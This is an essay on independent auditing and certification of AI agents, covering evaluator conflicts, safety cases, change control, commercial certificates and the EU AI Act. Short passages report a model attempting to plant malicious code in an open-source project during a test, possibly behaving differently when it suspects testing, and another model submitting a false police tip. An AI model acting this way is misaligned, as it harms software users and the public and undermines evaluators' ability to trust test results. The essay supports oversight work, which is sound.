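Most outside assessments of AI models depend on the developer's goodwill. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that external evaluators have an unequal relationship with the companies they assess and no uniform rules to protect them. A developer can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers, and whether the evaluator may publish the results. Brundage and colleagues found that companies sometimes don't disclose who the evaluators were.

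Financial interests can put pressure on assessors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that many assessors are small organisations that could easily come to depend on one AI company. It gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, which earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Assessors may also own shares in AI companies or hope to work for one later.

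The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1. Under it, an evaluator's pay can't depend on the results, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest and be free to choose its own methods.

Bak-Coleman thinks these safeguards are much too weak. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces ties among the Forum's members, AI companies and the charities that fund AI safety work. For example, the chief executive of one member used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. The sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who founded an AI company with his sister, gave her his shares and now assesses the company while she offers him a job at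 four times his salary.

These ties are a reason for caution, but they don't show that any evaluator has softened a report. The Gujarat researchers compared each auditor's readings with a second set, but nobody has done this for AI evaluators on a similar scale. Some evaluators depend less on developers than others. In the discussion of *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, wrote that losing Redwood's official relationships with developers would be unfortunate but would not threaten its existence.

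Strict rules would also exclude many of the people who understand the technology. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts own shares in frontier AI companies, and that former employees of private companies may be unable to sell theirs quickly. They would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit, but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. This is a reasonable compromise while experts are scarce, though a team member with a large stake could still do most of the auditing.

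Brundage's own institute, AVERI, illustrates how small this field is. *The Launch of AVERI* lists donors that include the AI Underwriting Company, which is behind the AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents, and current and former employees of frontier AI companies. No donor provides most of the money. AVERI staff also helped write AEF-1, which Brundage calls an early "bronze standard".

### What could make auditors more honest

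**Central payment** from a shared fund stops auditors from losing fees by reporting bad news. The money could come from a levy on developers or from governments. The European think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to support assessors through grants and competitions. For audits at AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay, and they called for progress towards such arrangements by the end of 2026.

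But paying evaluators centrally doesn't remove their fear of losing access, because a developer can still refuse to let them in again. Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 can't stop developers from using future access as leverage. In Gujarat, plants had to accept the auditor assigned to them, and a similar scheme for AI would need to give auditors a legal or contractual right of access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors sometimes do.

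**Random assignment** prevents a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor, but it needs a larger pool of competent auditors than AI has so far. A lottery might assign a biological weapons specialist to examine a hospital's containment layer. Random assignment would work better if an independent body drew names from a list of firms with the right skills and no ties to the company. Containment audits might be a good place to start because many software security firms could do them.

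**Accreditation** bodies can exclude incompetent auditors and withdraw recognition from firms that do poor work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes current AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, so shared standards of competence would help. But the auditors in Gujarat already needed the regulator's approval, and many still reported false readings. Brundage and colleagues want a stronger body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Such a body could repeat part of an audit, much as the technicians did in Gujarat.

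**Liability** makes an auditor pay for a careless or false report. It works only if someone discovers the error and can prove it, and for an AI agent that depends on good logs. The threat of lawsuits could lead auditors to narrow the scope of their audits or leave the field. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice.

Insurance creates a related incentive. Koivula and Tlaie recount how a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association that inspected and insured steam boilers. The association could lose money if its inspectors missed a crack. An insurer of hospital agents would have a similar reason to want honest audits if its policies covered the harm the agents were likely to cause.

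**Published reports** let buyers and other experts see what the auditor examined and left out. They are less useful when the company decides whether an audit is due, as in New York. A public register of every audit a company commissions would help, because the company could not withhold an unfavourable report without readers seeing that one was missing. Full reports may contain security details or trade secrets, so Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary and giving the complete version to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators.

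The Gujarat package has the best evidence behind it, and its repeat measurements are probably the easiest part to copy. A hospital group could pay one firm to audit its AI agents and another to recheck a random tenth of the results, without waiting for a new law or more auditors.

Honest reports may still achieve little. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties organisation, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. It considers New York's law too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that assessors still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to, and changing how assessors are paid would not fix this.

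Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that CDT also worries that developers could capture the system, or that expensive assessments could become "regulatory moats" that keep out smaller competitors. Industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights. Bogen, CDT's head of AI governance, argues that outside testers can't change how companies behave unless other tools back them up. For the refill agent, the hospital's contract could provide such a tool by requiring the supplier to switch off the agent's access to the prescribing system if an auditor finds a way around the containment layer, and to keep it off until a second audit confirms the repair.

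## What a certificate must rest on, and when it lapses

Auditors of the refill agent might find that the containment layer refuses every unlisted drug, that doctors judged 4 of 2,000 drafts dangerous, and that clinicians sign each draft after an average of nine seconds. Even if the auditors report all this honestly, somebody still has to combine the findings and decide whether the agent may handle the hospital's real requests.

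### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers often support such a decision with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and British law also requires them for offshore oil and gas installations.

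A *claim* is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the agent rarely drafts a dangerous refill". The *evidence* might be a test result, a proof or a set of records. The *argument*, which is easy to leave out, explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, 2,000 reviewed drafts support the claim about refills only if the requests behind them resemble those the agent will receive and the reviewers could see the patients' full records.

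The main claim for the refill agent could be that it is acceptably safe for drafting repeat prescriptions for this hospital's adult patients, provided that a clinician signs each one. Four smaller claims would support it:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't create a draft outside its boundary. | Every draft has to pass through the containment layer, which refuses any that breaks a rule. | A proof about the layer's code, failed attempts to reach the prescribing system by another route, and a monthly comparison of that system's drafts with the layer's log |
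| Drafts inside the boundary are rarely dangerous. | The approved list leaves out the riskiest drugs, and the agent notices most reasons not to renew the others. | Pharmacists' review of the list, and doctors' review of a sample of drafts against full records |
| Clinicians catch most of the dangerous drafts. | They have the time and the information to check each one. | Errors planted in a practice queue, and signing times |
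| Refusals and hand-overs don't leave patients without medicine. | Someone is on duty to take each case. | Staff rotas, and response times at night and at weekends |

The enforced boundary supports the first claim almost by itself. It also helps support the second, because a short drug list limits the harm a bad draft can do, but clinical accuracy needs its own evidence. The lisinopril refill for the pregnant patient was consistent with the first claim but was evidence against the second and third.

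### Safety cases for advanced AI

Joshua Clymer and colleagues applied the method to advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). They described four ways to argue that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A developer could argue that the system isn't capable of causing one, that control measures such as containment would stop it, that the system would behave well despite being capable, or that credible AI advisers vouch for the system. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute has published templates.

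Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think that AI safety cases have kept the name but dropped much of the method. Their main complaint is about timing. In established practice, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. The AI versions are mostly arguments that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it. Certification of an aircraft engine rests on both tests and years of documented design decisions, each of which removed or reduced a hazard.

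They also found faults in how safety cases are constructed. One published template claims that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and cites evidence directly, with no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Another proposal gives pretraining its own safety case, although decisions made then affect every later stage.

Some of this criticism is a bit hard on Clymer and colleagues, who said they were focusing on deployment decisions and that others could adapt the framework to training. The York researchers also offer only an illustrative case, so they haven't shown that a traditional safety case would catch problems in a frontier model that the newer kind misses. But their point about design seems right, and it favours containment. The hospital can't document how the supplier trained the model, but it can document that it gave the agent four narrow tools, left out the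 one for signing prescriptions and kept the prescribing system's password away from the agent, and why it made each choice.

A more worrying problem is that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard. Those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes a similar objection to safety cases for AI, and wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that collecting evidence about risks is what a proper safety case is for. A good safety case does serve that purpose, but the Nimrod's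 failed to even though it came from an industry with decades of practice.

One remedy, suggested by Clymer and colleagues, is to review the safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. Neither objection gives a hospital much reason to avoid paying a sceptical pharmacist to spend a week looking for flaws in its safety case.

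### Fixing the acceptable risk first

"Acceptably safe" means little until someone states how much risk is acceptable. Some *residual risk* remains after every precaution, and Feakins and colleagues explain that the duty holder, the person or organisation responsible for the system, must either accept it or do more to reduce it. British safety regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the duty holder may stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Requiring a second clinician to sign every refill might be grossly disproportionate, but ten more seconds of reading probably wouldn't be.

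The choice of risk level determines how much evidence the hospital needs. Let *d* be the share of drafts that are dangerous and *m* the chance that a clinician signs a dangerous draft. The rate of dangerous refills is then

*h* = *d* × *m*

Suppose the hospital will accept at most one dangerous refill in 100,000. In a practice queue with 50 planted errors, clinicians miss 5, which puts *m* at 10%. But missing 5 of 50 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 20%, so the cautious calculation is

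*d* ≤ (1/100,000) / 0.2 = 5/100,000

By the rule of three, doctors would have to review 60,000 drafts without finding a dangerous one. The combined confidence is somewhat below 95%, because the calculation relies on two uncertain estimates. If the hospital accepted one dangerous refill in 10,000, then 6,000 reviews would be enough.

This is why the hospital has to set the level before it sees any results. If doctors reviewed 6,000 drafts and the hospital then claimed that its level had always been one in 10,000, the agent would pass only because the level had been chosen to fit the evidence. The planted errors also have to be realistic. Clinicians may catch nine in ten wrong doses but miss most pregnancies when the agent has written that nothing relevant has changed.

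A similar division sets the standard for the containment layer. If the model would request an unlisted drug once in 1,000 refills and the hospital tolerates one such draft in 500,000, the layer may let through at most one forbidden request in 500. Makers of cars and chemical plants use calculations like this to assign a *safety integrity level*, a grade for how dependable a protective device must be. The method is better suited to a valve that sometimes sticks than to software. A coding error that lets one forbidden request through will let the same request through every time, so a proof is better evidence for the layer than a failure rate.

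### Agreeing on the tests line by line

Before testing starts, aircraft makers and their regulators settle what the certificate must rest on. For a new type of aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) establishes a *certification basis*, the list of requirements that the design must meet. In its certification plan, the manufacturer sets out how it will show compliance with each requirement, by test, analysis or inspection. If the aircraft has a novel feature that the existing rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

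The same process could work for frontier AI models, and would begin before training:

1. A developer that plans to use more than a set amount of computing power applies for permission to train. It describes the model, a timeline, the abilities it expects and its security measures.
2. During training, the regulator writes the requirements for release one by one, and the developer plans an experiment for each.
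3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the requirements.
4. If the model meets them all, the regulator states the conditions under which the developer may deploy it and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

The second step is the hard one for a general-purpose model, because nobody knows how to write a complete list of requirements and many tests aren't reliable enough to base a pass mark on. Computing power may also become a poor guide to which models are dangerous. A developer could also use an unapproved model inside the company, where a regulator would struggle to detect it.

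The refill agent is a much easier subject. One line might require that the agent have no other route to the prescribing system. In the agreed test, an outside tester might try a list of connections from the agent's environment, all of which must fail. Another line might require clinicians to miss fewer than 20% of dangerous drafts, and they would pass if they missed no more than 5 of 50 planted errors.

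The two sides should also agree in advance on how to interpret the results. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute later replayed the episode. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time and newer models between 0 and 13% of the time. Anthropic doubted that the newer models' better behaviour was due to their suspecting a test, while the institute thought the reason was unclear. If a certifier had required an attack rate below 15%, the newer models would have passed, but the two organisations would still have disagreed about whether the pass meant anything. A rule set beforehand could have specified how to treat runs in which the model mentions being tested.

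Careful agreement on tests doesn't guarantee that they are the right ones. In 2007 the FAA wrote special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's new 787. Boeing's analysis indicated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. It happened twice in January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. Boeing had concluded from its tests that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to the others. The FAA grounded the aircraft until Boeing had redesigned the battery installation. The original conditions hadn't prevented the failures, so protecting passengers depended on the FAA's power to suspend approval.

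### Changes that void the evidence

A 787 changes little from month to month, but the refill agent may get a new model in March, a reworded prompt in April and a new clinic's patients in May. Each change removes some of the support for the hospital's claims.

A system's permissions matter as much as its model. Brinsa recounts how Claude Haiku 4.5, while performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, came across a police appeal about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and submitted a false tip. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but didn't cover submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam. The same model couldn't have submitted the tip if it could only write text for a person to read. Brinsa concludes that approval should cover a documented combination of model, permitted actions and protective controls, and should be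 reopened when any of them changes.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells certification for agents, gives a fuller list. AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a July 2026 response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, would have banks reassess an agent after changes to:

- the model, its fine-tuning or its safety settings
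- prompts, guardrails and the sources from which the agent retrieves information
- tools, permissions, transaction limits and approval thresholds
- memory, autonomy and links with other agents
- logging, monitoring and human oversight
- hosting and critical suppliers
- the number and kind of customers, and the intended use.

Incidents, falling performance and new threats would also count. Repeating every test after every such change would be impractical for a hospital, so AIUC prefers to retest only what the change affects, where the institution can demonstrate that the rest is unaffected. An enforced boundary makes that much easier to demonstrate. If a new model's requests still reach the containment layer in the same fixed forms, the proof about the layer still holds.

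### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

Makers of medical devices used to face an awkward choice when they wanted to retrain an AI model. They could submit each significant change to the FDA and wait, or leave patients with the older version. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting manufacturers obtain approval for planned changes in advance, and Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022. The agency issued its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A *predetermined change control plan* works like this:

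1. **The manufacturer describes the changes.** The FDA wants a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can test. The description also covers whether the software will update itself or a person will release each update, and whether all users will get the same version.
2. **It writes a protocol for making them.** The protocol covers the data for training and testing, the retraining method, the performance tests with their pass marks, and the procedure for releasing an update and telling users about it.
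3. **It assesses the impact.** The manufacturer compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and considers how several changes might interact.
4. **The FDA reviews the plan with the device.** The plan is part of the application to market the device, and an authorised plan becomes part of the device's authorisation.
5. **The manufacturer makes a change and follows the protocol.** If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application, and records what it did. If the version fails, the manufacturer can't lower the pass mark and release it anyway.
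6. **Anything else goes back to the ordinary rules.** A significant change that the plan doesn't cover, or a departure from the protocol, may need a new application.

The FDA's 2019 paper gives the example of software that monitors intensive care patients for signs of instability. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms, and can release a version that does so. But if the retrained software can also predict instability fifteen minutes ahead, the manufacturer can't advertise this without a new review, because the plan didn't cover it.

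The refill agent may not count as a medical device, but the hospital and its certifier could copy the method. Some changes would fit such a plan much better than others:

| Change | Evidence about the limits | Evidence about clinical accuracy | Fit with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital rewords the prompt. | Still valid | Needs a retest | Good, with fixed test cases and pass marks |
| The hospital adds a named blood-pressure drug similar to those on the list. | The code is still valid, but pharmacists must review the list. | Needs a retest for that drug | Good, if the plan names the drug |
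| The hospital moves the agent to a new server. | Needs new checks for other routes to the prescribing system | Still valid | Good |
| The supplier releases a new version of the model. | Still valid if requests arrive in the same forms | Needs a full retest, including whether clinicians still catch the errors | Doubtful |
| The agent gets a tool for cancelling prescriptions. | Void until engineers extend the rules and the proof | Nothing yet covers cancellations. | Poor |
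| Transplant patients start using the agent. | The code is still valid, but the rules may not suit these patients. | Void for these patients | Poor |
| Monthly samples replace the clinician's signature on every refill. | Void, because an enforced rule has gone | The claim about clinicians loses its support. | None |

A new model version is probably the most common change and the hardest to plan for. The FDA's approach assumes that the manufacturer controls the retraining and can describe it beforehand. The hospital usually can't know what the supplier's next model will be like, so it can't describe the modification specifically. It could still fix the tests and pass marks in advance, keep the old version running until the new one passes, and have the supplier agree by contract not to withdraw the old one before then. That would keep most of the benefit of a plan, though a regulator might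 reasonably want to see the first few replacements itself.

The last row resembles what Utah intends for Doctronic. Moving from full review to sampling needs a separate decision, because the evidence that the earlier stage was safe depended partly on the clinicians' review.

### Surveillance, suspension and withdrawal

Certifiers also put time limits on certificates, partly because some changes go unnoticed. A certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. Product certificates from UL, an American testing company, also last three years, with yearly visits, according to AI CERTs. An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months and, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, stays valid only if technical testing takes place at least every three months.

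If an agent creates 200,000 drafts a year and is tested quarterly, a fault that appears the day after a test can persist through about 50,000 drafts before the next one. If the supplier updates the model every month, quarterly tests will examine only one version in three. A fixed schedule suits brakes, which wear at a fairly steady rate, but for software it works better as a backstop to a rule that certain changes trigger an immediate retest.

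*Suspension* makes a certificate temporarily invalid. Under the international rules for management systems, the certifier suspends a certificate when the client seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, refuses a surveillance audit or asks for a suspension. The client then usually has no more than six months to fix the problem. If it doesn't, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. AI CERTs reports that UL can suspend a certificate if the manufacturer changes the product without notice. Once UL withdraws a certificate, the manufacturer must remove the UL mark from the product.

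Withdrawing a certificate doesn't switch the agent off. If the hospital forgot to tell its IT department, the agent would keep drafting refills. An enforced boundary could prevent this. The certificate would list fingerprints of the approved model version, prompt, tool list and policy, and the authorization server would issue grants only while the certificate was in force and the running system matched the list. Adding an unapproved tool would then stop the agent within minutes, even if no auditor had noticed the change. Some suppliers don't let customers verify exactly which model version they are using, so the certificate might have to rely on the supplier's word for that entry.

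Stopping the agent can also cause harm. If it prepares 550 refills a day and the hospital has reassigned the staff who used to do this, a suspension on a Friday evening could leave patients without their medicine. A certifier should check that the hospital can work without the agent for a few weeks. Otherwise everyone involved will have a strong reason not to suspend it.

### Certificates now on sale

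A hospital can already buy several kinds of assurance, or ask a supplier for them. They differ mainly in what the assessor examines:

| Offering | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | Whether any particular agent stays within its limits |
| AIUC-1 | The controls on a particular agent or agent system, with attacks to test them | Agents, tools and settings outside the scope the supplier chose |
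| AICPA and AIUC offering | AIUC-1 together with a SOC 2 examination of the supplier's general controls | The hospital's own configuration and staff |
| BSI's performance assessment for large language models | The quality of a finished application's answers | Enforced limits on actions |
| BSI's AI risk management assessment | How well a developer identifies and controls the risks of one product | Regulatory conformity assessment |

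AIUC-1 comes closest to an audit of containment. AIUC, a venture-funded start-up, launched it in 2025. According to Sensiba (2026), one of the accredited auditors, an outside auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, while AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of test prompts. AIUC then issues the certificate. Under the July 2026 version, a supplier should restrict tool calls to approved functions, check their arguments, cap transactions and log every call. An outside party has to test the tool calls at least once a quarter.

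Some of the measures that matter most for the refill agent are optional in AIUC-1. A supplier "may" run the agent's code in a sandbox, check each tool call against a policy before execution, and require human approval for sensitive actions. An agent could therefore earn a certificate even if no clinician signs its refills. This flexibility makes sense in a standard that also has to cover customer service bots, but a hospital would have to ask which optional controls the auditor examined.

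Another weakness is that the supplier controls the scope. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one, which agent to certify, and with which tools and data. He advises buyers to be wary if the stated scope is just "the agent". KPMG's certificate is more specific: CFO Dive reports that it covers aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's professionals by voice to collect their expertise. Clients can't infer anything from it about the firm's other agents, and a KPMG spokesperson warned that certification doesn't eliminate risk.

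AIUC also has an unusual number of roles. According to Zeltser, it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. It accredits the auditors too, and Sensiba earned its full accreditation by carrying out an audit while AIUC watched. For ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, an outside accreditation body checks the certifiers. The supplier picks its auditor, and Schellman (2026), the first authorised firm, offers "certification guidance" along with evidence collection. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings came out too high.

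AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would directly cost AIUC money. The argument has some force, but how much depends on AIUC's share of the losses. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) announces a policy for a maker of voice agents that had passed more than 5,000 simulated attacks, but it attributes the cover to "leading insurers", so a buyer should ask how much of a claim AIUC itself would pay. An insurer also cares only about losses that lead to claims, and a patient may never find out that a refill harmed her.

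To its credit, AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that reliance on a few assurance providers could create false confidence across many institutions at once. It also said that a supplier's certificate can't show that a bank has configured an agent properly, and that the bank must decide for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced a joint offering with AIUC. The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). In a SOC examination, an accountant assesses whether a service company's controls over customer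 data are suitably designed and work in practice (Journal of Accountancy, 2026). The combination should help a hospital that has to check both a supplier's data security and the supplier's AI agent.

But the Journal of Accountancy also reports that technology vendors have begun to promise "fast and easy" SOC reports, and Zeltser thinks competition for repeat business could weaken AIUC-1 audits in the same way. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). A buyer comparing two reports next year may need to check which criteria each auditor used.

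The British Standards Institution (BSI) launched its schemes five days before the AICPA's announcement. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* explains that the language-model assessment tests a finished application, with the customer's own data, prompts and guardrails, for qualities such as correct answers, factual consistency and good summaries. The customer receives an independent evaluation of the application's strengths and weaknesses. This evaluation could support the claim that the agent rarely drafts a dangerous refill if the test cases included patients like the woman on lisinopril.

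BSI's risk management assessment leads to a certificate and the right to use a BSI mark. It draws on the US government's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894, an international guide to managing AI risk. It is more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 because it covers a single product, but a developer might manage risks conscientiously and still have a flaw in its containment layer.

The hospital could match these offerings to the claims in its safety case. AIUC-1's tests of tool calls are relevant to whether the agent can leave its boundary, and BSI's performance tests to the quality of the agent's drafts. The hospital will have to collect its own evidence that its clinicians catch dangerous drafts at the end of a long shift and that somebody answers the hand-overs on a Sunday, because no supplier's certificate will show either.

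## How the European Union certifies high-risk AI

The EU AI Act requires companies to put any AI system that it classes as high-risk through a conformity assessment before selling it, whereas a bank can choose whether to ask a supplier for an AIUC-1 certificate or a BSI test report. In most cases, the company selling the system carries out the assessment itself. Breaking the Act's rules could cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act: Guidance On Classifying High-risk AI Systems*.

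### One loan agent, from classification to sale

Suppose a software company wants to sell European banks an agent that assesses loan applications. The agent reads each application, fetches the applicant's credit history, calculates a score and drafts a recommendation for a loan officer. The EU AI Act calls the company the *provider*, because it develops the system and sells it under its own name. A bank that uses the agent is a *deployer*.

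The company first has to work out whether the agent is high-risk. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains the two ways a system can qualify. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, regulated under the laws listed in the Act's Annex I, such as those on toys and medical devices. Or its intended purpose may be listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Annex III includes assessing people's creditworthiness, so the loan agent is high-risk.

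The loan officer's involvement doesn't change this. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission reasons that a person's involvement does not alter what a system is for, according to another Mondaq summary. The Act exempts some systems that only perform a minor task in a listed area, such as sorting incoming documents. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and scoring borrowers is profiling.

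The company then has eight things to do:

1. **Meet the technical requirements.** It has to manage risks, check the quality of its data, build in logging, give banks clear instructions, provide for human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
2. **Set up a quality management system.** This is a set of written procedures for jobs such as design, testing, data handling and reporting faults.
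3. **Write the technical documentation.** It has to demonstrate that the agent meets the requirements, clearly enough for an authority to check. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form.
4. **Carry out the conformity assessment.**
5. **Sign an EU declaration of conformity.** The company takes responsibility for the agent's compliance and keeps the declaration for ten years.
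6. **Add the CE marking.** This is the mark, familiar from toys and kettles, by which a provider indicates that a product meets the EU rules that apply to it.
7. **Register the agent** in an EU database.
8. **Monitor it after sale.** The company collects and reviews the banks' experience to see whether the agent needs correcting, and reports serious incidents. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, only three months before the duty begins.

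### Who does the assessment

For the loan agent, step 4 is a procedure called *internal control*. DATUREX's copy of *Annex VI* lists three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act. It examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the agent meets the requirements. Finally, it verifies that its design process and monitoring plan for the agent match the documentation.

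Nobody outside the company takes part in the assessment. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, the result is a declaration rather than a certification. The CE marking looks the same to a buyer either way, so a bank that sees it on the loan agent knows only that the company has declared its own product compliant.

Under the alternative procedure, in Annex VII, a *notified body* examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out third-party assessments. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require this procedure. These systems identify people at a distance, categorise them by physical features, or infer their emotions. Providers of systems that mark exams, rank job applicants, score borrowers or assist judges assess those systems themselves.

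According to the Act's recitals, which explain its reasons, lawmakers limited third-party assessment in the first phase because professional certifiers had long experience of product safety but not of the risks high-risk AI systems pose. That was a fair concern in 2024, when requiring outside assessment of every listed use would probably have created a long queue for a few inexperienced assessors. But the limit leaves the checking to market surveillance authorities, the national regulators who can demand documents and order corrections once a system is in use, and a rejected loan applicant may never learn enough to complain to them.

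AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment procedure in that product's own law. If a medical device needs a notified body, that body also checks the AI requirements. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own goods if they have followed *harmonised standards*, European technical standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. A toymaker can do this for a toy containing high-risk AI only if it has also followed harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's technical requirements for AI. The Commission has not yet cited any standard for those requirements. If it still hasn't when the duties begin, and there are no substitute specifications, the toymaker will have to pay a notified body to assess the toy.

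Airlines are mostly outside this system. Aviation has its own regulator and certificates, and the Act only obliges the Commission to take the AI requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. Regulation 2026/1744 moved machinery into the group of products the Act mostly doesn't cover directly, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

### When a changed system needs a new assessment

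A provider has to repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines this as a change made after the system goes on sale or into use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the technical requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

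The company might replace the language model inside its loan agent. If it planned for such replacements in the first assessment, with tests and pass marks, the new model is not a substantial modification. Otherwise, the company must decide whether the new model affects compliance. Selling the same agent to landlords for screening tenants would change its purpose and require a new assessment, unless the company had planned for that change.

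This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans, except that under internal control nobody outside the company reviews the plan. The company might write that it will "update the model periodically" and later argue that it had foreseen every update. A regulator could reject that argument, but probably only after the banks had used the new version for months.

A plan based on an enforced boundary would be better. The company could define a planned model change as one that leaves the agent's tools, permissions and rules unchanged, and a bank could check this by comparing two configuration files. Someone would still need to test whether the new model scores borrowers as accurately as the old one.

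### Agents built on general models

The loan company probably didn't train its own language model. The Act classifies the finished system by its intended purpose, so the loan company is the provider of a high-risk system and the model's developer is its supplier. A general-purpose model does not become high-risk merely because someone could build a loan agent with it, and its developer has separate duties under the Act. The loan company and the developer must agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the developer will give. Since the 2026 amendments, regulators can fine companies that fail to do so.

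A bank could also become a provider unintentionally if it buys a general office agent for summarising documents and its lending department starts using it to score applicants. This changes the system's purpose to a high-risk one, so the bank takes over the provider's duties. The original vendor must share documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the bank access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its agent into a high-risk system. Many vendors will presumably add such a clause to their terms, and a bank that ignored it would have to assess the system with little information about how it works.

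Under the draft guidelines, splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid the rules. If one agent gathers financial records, a second calculates the score and a third drafts the decision, they count as a single system because together they influence a decision about a person. The guidelines were still open to revision after the consultation closed in June 2026.

An AI agent that could do high-risk work isn't high-risk under Annex III of the EU AI Act if the provider's stated purpose doesn't match a use listed there. But a line in a manual does little to keep an office agent from doing that work when it can open any file in the bank. To make the exclusion hold, a vendor could block the agent's access to credit histories.

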